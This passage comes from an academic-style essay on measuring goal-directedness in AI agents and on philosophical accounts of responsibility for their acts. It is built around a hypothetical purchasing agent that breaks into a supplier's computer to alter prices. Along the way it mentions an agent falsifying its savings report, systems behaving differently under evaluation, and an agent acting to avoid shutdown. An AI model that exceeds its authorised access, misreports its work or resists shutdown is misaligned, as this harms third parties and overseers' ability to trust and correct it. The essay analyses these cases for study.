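0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

| How often the system picks the goal action | Score in bits |
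|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 nats instead of 1 bit for the perfect policy and 0.19 nats instead of 0.28 bits for the one that succeeds 80% of the time.

The result at the bottom of the table follows from the definition. A system that reliably avoids the goal scores as high as one that reliably reaches it, because in both cases the goal predicts the behaviour perfectly. For example, a purchasing agent that always chose the most expensive supplier would score as high for "low prices" as one that always chose the cheapest. MacDermott and colleagues say that this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident. They also suggest a version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance, but keep the unsigned one for simplicity.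 Anyone who reports an unsigned score therefore has to say whether the system tends to reach the goal or avoid it.

The maximum score also grows with the number of choices in a task and the number of options for each. One choice among eight options can yield up to 3 bits, and ten choices between two options can yield up to 10. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and a longer task can provide more of it. So a higher score on a longer task doesn't show that the system is more goal-directed.

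### Which goal, and measured where?

Often nobody knows what goal a system might have. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to these cases by searching through a class of possible goals and keeping the highest score. They tried both versions in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a target square without going over a cliff. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time and otherwise optimally scored 2.4 (in natural-logarithm units) for the goal that the simulation rewarded, but 26.1 for the best explanatory goal found using a neural network.

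Enlarging the target from one square to three made the task easier. The score of the best policy for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies do well on the easier task and success is therefore weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed at about 34. The policy always went to the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal, reaching only those squares, explained its behavior better than the official one.

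The class of goals has to be limited. If it includes goals about the system's own actions, any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score, because we can always say that its goal was to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that we would learn little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. We have to measure it towards an effect of the text instead.

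The score also depends on the test conditions. A mouse that always turns right scores zero for seeking cheese if the cheese is on the left in half the trials, but gets the full 1 bit if the cheese is on the right in every trial. Moving the cheese, as in Kenton's approach, would expose the habit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods might separate true goals from accidental ones, but they leave this to future work.

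They also prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. In the purchasing example, if the agent can affect the retailer's costs only through the prices in the supplier's file, it will score at least as high for controlling those prices as for controlling the costs. The score alone therefore can't show whether the agent wanted the false prices for their own sake or as a means of saving money.

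### Tests on language models

A system can do badly at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what its own skills would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow 18 cm, and it actually builds 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. A model with poor measuring skills could score 1 with a shorter tower.

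Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, in a simulated world of three to five blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was off by around 10%. The tasks included building the tall tower, working out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those two towers despite random disruptions, and both planning and building them without knowing the heights in advance. To find out what each model could achieve, the researchers tested component skills separately, such as estimating the height of one block, then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task using the model's typical errors. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

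Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

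Goal-directedness also differed from performance. No model built the two towers perfectly when the simulation disrupted its moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than the others at the full task. In a further test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement closed only part of the gap between its results and what its skills allowed.

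The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, but the evidence is limited because all the tasks involved stacking a few blocks. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, but left them out because they kept making up the simulation's replies. Most current agents use reasoning models, so the study doesn't measure how goal-directed today's agents are.

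The method also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model has little drive towards any goal, or that it is also pursuing another goal.

### Looking inside the model

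An agent trying its best to reach a destination can still take a wrong turn if its map is wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, ranging from no obstacles to a full maze. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

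The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Every move was optimal in open grids, compared with two-thirds in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

Then Arghal and colleagues added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games.

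If they are right, this is a small-scale example of a model being drawn to something nobody asked it to pursue. Low prices could have a similar effect on a purchasing agent, since so much writing about purchasing treats them as a sign of success. The agent might have picked up its extra goal this way in the version of the break-in where the manager only asked for stock at the listed price.

Arghal and colleagues examined how the model represented its surroundings by training a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. Its estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on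 the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is suggestive, but the figure probably overstates how much the map explains. The model has only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the real grid also accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, changing a single layer had no effect on its choices, while changing all layers at once did. The probe shows that the model contains information about the grid, but not that the model uses it in the way the map suggests.

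A second probe, meant to detect the model's plans, predicted its next move 66% of the time when applied after the model had finished reasoning. The probe was better at predicting five moves in a row before the reasoning than after it, but even then it was right only 7% of the time. Guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, so the model seems to have some rough plan beyond its next step.

### The Functional Intentionality Test

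Regulators may need something simpler than a probe. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose the Functional Intentionality Test, which rates a system's observable behaviour from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- Purpose: its behaviour keeps to a stable objective.
- Foresight: it anticipates the later consequences of its actions.
- Volition: it starts actions that go beyond what the prompt asked for.
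- Temporal commitment: it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- Coherence: its steps and its explanations fit together as means to an end.

The overall score is the plain average of the five ratings. A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari chose the dimensions because courts and philosophers have long used such features to infer intent, but do not claim that the test detects consciousness or makes a system a legal person.

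Chiappetta and Mahari want a system's level to determine how closely people supervise it. Ordinary monitoring is enough at the lower levels. Systems at the middle levels need safeguards such as approval checkpoints, limits on tools and detailed logs. At the highest levels, in fields like health care and finance, people should have to approve every high-impact action. Since memory, planning depth and access to tools are design choices, developers can also lower a system's level, and Chiappetta and Mahari think systems shouldn't reach the highest levels by default. They hold that responsibility never passes to the software, but worry that it may get lost among developers, deployers and users.

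Their example is a hypothetical system that drafts commercial contracts and revises them without being told to. They give it a score of about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses. That score is on the boundary, so if another evaluator rated the system one point lower on a single dimension, the average would be 2.8 and the system would drop to level 2.

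Averaging can also hide a risky combination of ratings. Suppose a system scores 3 on everything, and its developer reduces its planning depth so that its foresight falls to 1. Its average is now 2.6, so it moves down a level and would need less supervision. Yet it is as persistent and as ready to act unprompted as before, and it has become worse at anticipating harm. Chiappetta and Mahari recognise that such a combination calls for limits on what the system may start by itself, but a regulator would have to look at the separate ratings to notice it.

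Nobody has validated the test yet. Chiappetta and Mahari describe it as a proposal whose tasks, thresholds and scoring still need work, and they warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation. The choice of evaluator matters too. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) contains ratings of six products from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including goal formation. A companion system called Airi scored 3.71 during active use, and none of the others scored above 2.43. Presgraves developed Airi, did all the ratings alone, and scored the other five products mainly from public documents. He discloses this, but a court would still want ratings from someone else.

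### Can anyone measure it objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes the relation between a system and the model someone chose to describe it, not a property of the system alone.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern odd cases in which, they conclude, MEG can't separate pursuing a goal from doing nothing in particular. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way for the mouse to get cheese as any other. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is also a perfect way to reach the black hole. MEG gives a score of zero in both cases because every policy is equally successful. If one reads the score as an amount of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do, zero is the right answer,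 because the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence about whether it is pursuing the goal.

A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. All of these goals predict the same run across the grid. The purchasing agent's behaviour likewise fits "reduce the price of this order", "reduce the retailer's costs" and "produce a report that will please the manager".

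Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG treats the agent as acting alone in an otherwise random world. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and that depends on what the other expects of it. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations quickly become too large. This limitation matters for commercial agents, which may spend much of their time negotiating with one another.

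They also don't think that looking inside a system solves the problem, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another network to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes in general, because the experiment used the weights of many separate networks, while Arghal and colleagues read the activity of a single model as it worked. But Arghal's probe only located the goal square on the grid, which doesn't establish that the model was trying to get there.

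One reply is that a score can be useful even though it depends on a frame of reference, as a car's speed does. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the methods only in suitable settings. Two laboratories that agree on the goal, the options and the test environment should get the same MEG score for the same policy.

Experiments can also narrow down the description of a goal. If two candidate goals predict the same behaviour, a tester can set up a situation in which their predictions differ. An agent whose goal is to reduce the retailer's real costs should ignore a chance to falsify its own savings report, while an agent whose goal is to please the manager might take it. These tests won't permanently establish one goal, since there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. But a dispute usually involves only a few rival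 explanations, and it may be enough to decide between those.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, with other agents and people present, to see how persistently the agents act and whether they respect norms. Such simulations can be used alongside the other measures. A MEG score would be most informative when measured in a good simulation, though it becomes outdated if people start using the agents in new ways.

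### What a score could show in court

Suppose the supplier sues, and an expert has to examine the purchasing agent. MacDermott and colleagues explain that calculating a MEG score requires running other policies in the same environment, so the expert would need a working copy of the retailer's setup and the supplier's system, not just the logs of the break-in. The expert would also need many runs, because a single break-in could be a fluke.

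The most useful test would vary the agent's instructions. If the agent breaks in only when the manager tells it to cut costs, this suggests it was looking for a way to achieve the manager's goal. If it also breaks in when the manager asks only for goods at the listed price, the goal of saving money must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's training or the retailer's standing instructions. The expert could then replace the standing instructions and see whether the behaviour stops. These results would help a court work out where the behaviour came from.

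The answer would still depend on which goals the expert tested. An agent may score low for "reduce costs" and high for "finish the task quickly" if breaking in is faster than negotiating. Each side could choose the candidate goal that suits its case. A low score also doesn't prove that the agent had no goal, because the expert may have failed to measure what the agent was pursuing.

A score from one setting may not apply in another. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and others of strict limits on inferring a system's goals from its behaviour when conditions change or when its picture of the world is wrong. A developer's tests with a simulated supplier may therefore reveal little about what the agent would do with a real one, whose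 computers have weaknesses the simulation lacked.

Even a perfect score on these measures would leave out much of what matters for responsibility, such as whether the system understands that breaking into a computer is wrong, and whether that understanding would stop it. A chess program pursues checkmate very consistently with no idea of right and wrong, and a purchasing agent could pursue low prices in the same way.

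Scores for goal-directedness don't measure anyone's control over the system. The agent's score would be the same whether the retailer could have blocked the break-in with one setting or had no means of preventing it. The date of the test may matter more to the court than the score. If the developer's tests before release had shown that the model had a strong tendency to pursue savings by any available means, the results would be evidence of what the developer knew.

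## Compatibilist conditions for responsibility

People often argue that an AI agent can't be responsible for anything because it only does what its training and inputs cause it to do. Humans, too, may only do what earlier events cause them to do. According to determinism, the state of the world at any moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true and the purchasing manager orders a break-in, that decision follows from causes that existed before the manager was born.

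Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their decisions even if earlier causes determined them, and incompatibilists deny it. List notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that almost 60% of the philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists. For compatibilists, responsibility depends on how an act came about. Someone who knocks over a vase while sleepwalking and someone who throws a vase in anger both move because of earlier causes, but only the thrower made a decision. So being a trained program doesn't by itself prevent an AI system from being responsible. The system would need whatever capacities make the thrower responsible, and compatibilists disagree about what those are.

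### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is for a thing or an act, such as smoking a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. If someone wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

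Frankfurt compares drug addicts who have the same craving. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to stay clean but takes the drug anyway, and so does not act of their own free will. The willing addict is glad to act on the craving and is responsible for taking the drug, even though the craving would have led them to take it in any case. Frankfurt calls an addict who doesn't care which desire they act on a "wanton".

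*Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis by Gudmunsen, groups this view with other "real self" accounts, on which an act must fit what the agent wants or values on reflection. Some of these use values or long-term plans instead of second-order desires. In all of them, only the fit at the time of the act matters, not how the agent came to have those values.

A purchasing agent might have something comparable to Frankfurt's second-order desires if it checks its draft plans against a set of values and discards those that conflict. But Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are only more desires, and asked why they should have any special authority. The objection is especially pressing for software because a developer can add one layer that reviews the agent's plans and another that reviews the reviews, and it isn't obvious why any of these layers should count as the system's own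 view.

### Guidance control

In 1969, Frankfurt had also argued that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. In his thought experiment, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and is ready to force him if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he still seems responsible for it.

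In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus on the process that actually produced the act, which they call a mechanism. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism, and hypnosis is another. They argue that responsibility requires guidance control, which an agent has when the mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons and is the agent's own.

Moderate reasons-responsiveness combines a demanding standard for recognising reasons with a lenient one for acting on them:

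- Regular receptivity: across a range of possible situations, the agent would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows the agent's values and beliefs.
- Weak reactivity: in at least one possible situation where the agent has sufficient reason to act differently, the agent does so for that reason.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, use an example to explain why an agent must recognize reasons in a consistent pattern. Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he would not also see $2,000 or $5,000 as a reason, he hasn't grasped why the price matters. Fischer and Ravizza set a lower standard for acting on reasons because they think a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Michael McKenna, among others, thinks that reacting to a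 sufficient reason in just one situation is not enough.

The ownership condition deals with cases where someone has installed the mechanism by hypnosis or brainwashing. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. They come to see their choices as affecting the world, and they accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for how they act. They must also base this view of themselves on appropriate evidence.

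A developer could easily train a model to write that it accepts the blame for its actions. If the model writes this only because training rewarded it, it does not meet the evidence requirement. Children also learn to accept blame partly because adults reward them for it, but they have years of experience of what their choices do and how people respond. An AI agent could have somewhat similar evidence if it keeps a memory of its past actions and their results, but would have very little if it starts every task with no memory of the last one.

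### Responsibility in degrees

Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as all or nothing, although they accept that people can deserve more or less blame. Coates and Swenson argue that responsibility itself comes in degrees. They imagine two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia was seriously depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a film he had already seen many times.

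Both friends meet the minimum standard, since either would have left home to collect a million dollars or to escape a fire. But Marcia seems less blameworthy. Coates and Swenson explain this by how much the situation would have to change for each friend to have sufficient reason to act otherwise and to act on it. It might have taken something as drastic as the fire to move Marcia, while a duller film might have been enough for Thomas. The smaller the necessary change, the more reactive and the more responsible the person is.

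Receptivity also varies. Young adolescents recognise some of the reasons that adults recognise, but less consistently, and Coates and Swenson use this to explain why we blame them less.

This measure suits AI agents unusually well because investigators can rerun them in many slightly different situations, which nobody can do with Marcia. If adding "stay within the law" to the purchasing agent's instructions prevents the break-in, the agent is highly reactive, at least to that kind of reason. If it stops only when told that the break-in will bankrupt the retailer, it is less reactive.

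In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) defends a different explanation, in which praise and blame depend partly on how difficult it is to act well and how much the person would have to sacrifice. A hungry person who keeps a lost wallet is less blameworthy than a rich person who does the same. Nelkin argues that even a fine-grained measure of reasons-responsiveness does not fully capture these factors. Two people might be equally likely to keep a promise even if one finds it much harder.

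It's unclear what difficulty would mean for an AI agent. Haggling with a supplier may take it more steps than changing a price file, but may not involve the kind of effort or sacrifice that excuses people. If nothing is ever hard for the agent, difficulty can't excuse the break-in. But difficulty seems to matter only for agents that already meet the minimum conditions for responsibility, so the lack of this excuse wouldn't make software more blameworthy than any human.

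### Free will without consciousness

List defines free will by three conditions:

- Intentional agency: the system acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Causal control requires that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and that it would still have acted with the same intention in similar circumstances. Someone who raises an arm to vote "yes" usually meets this test. Each of their brain cells could have been in a slightly different state without changing the vote, so the intention explains the act better than the exact state of the cells does.

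Unlike Frankfurt, List requires alternative possibilities, which seem hard to reconcile with a deterministic program. He responds by distinguishing levels of description. A complete description of a computer's internal state may allow only one next step, but many different internal states fit the description of the purchasing agent as wanting lower prices and knowing about the price file. Some of those states lead to a break-in and others to haggling. At the level of goals and choices, the agent therefore has more than one option.

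List would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Not every program that picks the best option meets this condition. One can describe a chess computer as choosing among moves, but also as following a rule that assigns one move to each position, and the description in terms of choice isn't clearly better. A complex AI system can meet the condition even if it waits for a prompt before doing anything, since List requires free will only while the system is active.

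One difficulty with this test is that the best available explanation depends on what we know. If researchers learned to trace every decision of the purchasing agent through its internal workings, they might no longer need to mention its choices. On a strict reading of the test, the agent would then lose its free will without having changed. List can avoid this by treating the usefulness of an explanation as evidence of free will rather than as its definition, but free will would then need a separate definition.

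The philosopher Frank Martela has applied these conditions to two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary type of killer drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he found that both meet all three. He told The Debrief that to understand and predict the latest AI agents, we need to assume they have free will. Martela calls this "functional" free will and does not claim that the agents are conscious. He reached the result by applying a definition, not by running an experiment, and Spitenik's abilities are stipulated because it is imaginary.

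*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List confuses free will with functional autonomy, and that developers could use such claims to deflect blame. It cites research in which people attributed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. These findings suggest that List's definition departs from what many people mean by free will, but they don't show that it is useless for explaining behaviour, which is the definition's purpose.

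List and Martela both hold that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. List thinks that many animals have free will but lack the moral cognition that responsibility requires. Martela draws a comparison with dogs and their owners in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* and says that the main responsibility still lies with the developer. On this view, a developer could not deflect blame merely by proving that the purchasing agent had free will in the sense that a dog does.

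### Testing the purchasing agent

Investigators with a working copy of the purchasing agent could look for evidence of most of these capacities.

| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | It keeps the plan to break in after checking it against its values | It abandons the plan whenever it reviews it |
| Receptivity | It recognises reasons against bribery and fraud as well as hacking | It recognises only prohibitions in its instructions |
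| Reactivity | It stops when told that the supplier would suffer a serious loss | It breaks in whatever anyone tells it |
| Ownership | It uses records of its past actions to correct its behaviour | It accepts blame just as readily for things it didn't do |
| Causal control (List) | Removing its goal of saving money prevents the break-in | It breaks in even without that goal |

The agent could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it might give up the break-in if told that the police were watching. That would be enough for weak reactivity, which requires only that the agent respond to some sufficient reason, but it would not show that the agent recognises moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require some recognition of moral reasons to exclude people who respond very well to threats and rewards but to nothing else.

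Receptivity and reactivity are capacities, like the dimensions of an agency profile, so they can be the same in all three versions of the break-in. Frankfurt's account distinguishes the versions by what the agent endorses. An agent that carries out the manager's order may endorse only obedience, while an agent that adopted lower prices as its own goal may also endorse what it is trying to achieve.

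A harder problem is deciding what to hold constant. Fischer and Ravizza ask how the same mechanism would behave if the reasons were different, but critics have long complained that they give no general rule for what counts as the same mechanism. An AI agent's instructions help produce its behaviour, so adding "stay within the law" may give the old mechanism a new reason or replace it with a new mechanism. If the instructions are part of the mechanism, investigators who change them may no longer be testing the agent that broke in, even though the test seemed easy to run on software.

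### The manipulation argument

Even if the agent met all the conditions about its present capacities, its developer would have shaped its goals on purpose. Derk Pereboom uses cases of deliberate shaping to argue against compatibilism. In his four cases, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons, and each time Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions:

1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's reasoning directly at the time of the killing.
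2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that this would lead him to kill White.
3. A strict upbringing in his home and community made him reason this way.
4. Ordinary causes in a deterministic world made him reason this way.

One can set out the argument as follows:

- Premise 1: Plum is not responsible in the first case, although he meets the compatibilist conditions.
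- Premise 2: No difference between one case and the next affects his responsibility.
- Intermediate conclusion: Plum is not responsible in the fourth case.
- Premise 3: If determinism is true, all human acts are like the fourth case in the relevant way.
- Conclusion: If determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything, and so compatibilism is false.

In Alfred Mele's zygote case, Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She assembles a zygote atom by atom so that the resulting person, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up, deliberates rationally, and performs the act. If Diana's plan means that Ernie isn't responsible, and if people who grow from ordinary zygotes in the same universe don't differ from him in any relevant way, then nobody in that universe is responsible.

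An AI developer is more like the neuroscientists in Pereboom's second case than like Diana. The neuroscientists give Plum a tendency and rely on circumstances for the rest, much as developers train general dispositions and can't foresee every situation. But the neuroscientists want White dead, while the developer of the purchasing agent presumably didn't want anyone to break into a supplier's system. Some of the discomfort about Plum may come from the neuroscientists' plan to kill White, and that part wouldn't carry over to ordinary AI development.

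### What the replies mean for developers

McKenna distinguishes two kinds of compatibilist reply, which Gudmunsen applies to designed agents. On the hard-line reply, premise 1 is false and the manipulated person is responsible. Frankfurt takes this line, holding that a manipulator could create a morally free agent. Watson does too, because he sees no relevant difference between being shaped by a person and being shaped by nature.

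On the hard-line reply, an AI agent with the right capacities could be responsible regardless of who made it or why. This would not excuse the developer. Diana deliberately brought about Ernie's act, and the reply is consistent with both of them being responsible for it.

The soft-line reply accepts that the manipulated person isn't responsible but rejects premise 2, usually because of how the person acquired their values. Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has always loved hard work. Beth has other interests until her dean hires scientists to give her Ann's values without her consent. The two women now think alike, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, because the scientists overrode Beth's existing values.

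This explanation fits Beth better than Ernie, because Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to override. Fischer therefore gives a soft-line reply when neuroscientists manipulate Plum as an adult, but holds that Plum is responsible if they programmed him at the start of his life, because the mechanism is then his own.

The same distinction could apply within the supply chain of an AI agent. The developer's original training resembles the creation of Ernie. If the retailer later trains the model to ignore its scruples about hacking, that more closely resembles what happened to Beth. Someone who shares Fischer's view could say that the agent owns the dispositions the developer gave it but not those the retailer imposed. Later training by the developer would raise the same issue, since there is no agreed point at which a model has values that someone could override.

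Gudmunsen wants a soft-line reply that also covers Ernie, and starts from a proposal by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. They hold that people are responsible for an act only if its causal source, the factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to the act, lies in them. Hannah Tierney and David Glick object with the case of a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might be the causal source, but the driver is surely still responsible.

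Gudmunsen responds by counting only other agents' actions, so that someone is not responsible for an act if another agent's action is its causal source. The other agent need not have intended the act, so a developer could undermine a system's autonomy by accident. Gudmunsen concludes that present AI systems can't be responsible, since their designers are the causal source of most of what they do. Systems that evolve under something like natural selection might be an exception.

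Gudmunsen accepts the view's awkward consequence that Beth would be autonomous if a freak electrical storm had given her exactly the same new values. The claim about present AI systems is also open to doubt. Gudmunsen argues that a designed agent would act differently if its designers had intended a different function, but this may not be true of the break-in if the developer tried to train the model not to hack and failed. The tendency to hack could instead come from text written by millions of people, none of whom is individually its causal source. Under Gudmunsen's own condition, the developer would then not undermine the agent's autonomy with respect to the break-in.

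If a soft-line reply does rule out the agent's responsibility, the developer becomes an obvious candidate for blame, but whether the developer deserves it still depends on what the developer knew and could have prevented.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

These arguments treat responsibility as one thing. Watson separated attributability from accountability in the 1990s, and David Shoemaker later argued that answerability is different from both:

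- Attributability: the act expresses something about the agent, such as its character or what it cares about.
- Answerability: it makes sense to ask the agent to justify the act, because the act reflects its judgement about reasons.
- Accountability: other people can fairly demand better of the agent and respond to its failure with resentment or sanctions.

Attributability is probably the easiest condition for an AI system to meet. If the purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's system in one run out of a thousand, the break-in reveals little about the agent. If it looks for weaknesses in suppliers' systems whenever it has the chance, it has a stable disposition, and calling it unscrupulous is informative. This does not require consciousness, unless one thinks that a system must have feelings to care about anything. On that view, the disposition of a system without feelings may be a defect,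 like a car's tendency to pull to the left, rather than a character trait.

An agent is answerable for an action only if the reasons it gives are the ones that led it to act. Producing a justification on request is not enough, since any chatbot can do that. If the agent says it broke in because the retailer was short of money, it should behave differently when the retailer has plenty. To answer for the wrong it did, and not only for choosing a cheap method, the agent must also understand why the supplier's loss counts against the break-in.

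In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, so an AI system could in principle be a moral agent. She defines moral agency by what a system can do, including acting intentionally, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. But she concludes that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems do not qualify. In her view, they have only minimal moral competence, and they have no mental states, and hence no intentions, on either an approach like Dennett's or one that requires the right kind of internal representations.

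List is more optimistic about the mental states. He cites a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found representations of places and times inside language models, and argues that a system may form something like beliefs because accurate representations help it do its task. This doesn't show that models also have goals of their own. His disagreement with Semler is partly empirical, and Semler's verdict applies to the systems of early 2025.

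Gudmunsen is also more optimistic about responsiveness to moral reasons. On that account, even simple animals respond crudely to a few moral reasons, but an adequate moral agent must respond to about as wide and precise a range as the average human does. An AI system could manage this, but only by deferring to human moral judgement. The purchasing agent might avoid hacking in every relevant situation because people have said that it is wrong, without understanding why. Gudmunsen and Semler can therefore agree that such a system lacks something, even though it behaves well.

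Semler also distinguishes deontic moral agents, which can act wrongly, from responsible moral agents, which can also be responsible for doing so. If an AI system were only a deontic agent, its break-in could be a moral wrong for which the system was not responsible. Semler uses the distinction to identify genuine responsibility gaps. She thinks no current system is either kind of agent, so for now the break-in is closer to a harmful event than to a wrong that the software committed.

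Accountability is the hardest condition for an AI agent to meet, because the agent seems to have nothing to lose. It owns no money, and nobody has shown that it can suffer or feel remorse. A company can be accountable without being conscious because it has assets to pay with, and its owners and staff notice when it has to pay. List compares AI systems to companies in arguing that AI systems can have free will, but the comparison seems weaker for accountability.

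Retraining or shutting down an AI agent might change how it or other agents behave. An agent may act to avoid a shutdown if it expects the shutdown to keep it from reaching its goal. The threat of shutdown would then be a useful deterrent, but that wouldn't show that the agent deserves to be shut down, or that the shutdown is a punishment rather than a repair.

This may satisfy someone who thinks blame is mainly a way to improve future behaviour, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks blame calls for guilt in the wrongdoer. Semler takes a position between these, holding that an AI system without consciousness could be a responsible moral agent but could not fill some of the roles humans have in a moral community. Even if the purchasing agent reached that standard, the supplier would still need a person or a company to recover its $100,000 from.

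## Whether more agency in the machine means less responsibility for people

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does. On this view, the people behind the purchasing agent may not be responsible for the break-in, even if the agent itself can't answer for it. Developers and deployers could use this argument as a defence, since it implies that the more the machine decided for itself, the less they are to blame.

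### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias explains that the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. Someone who accidentally burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

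A learning machine can behave in ways that no manual describes. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The mistake may not be a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

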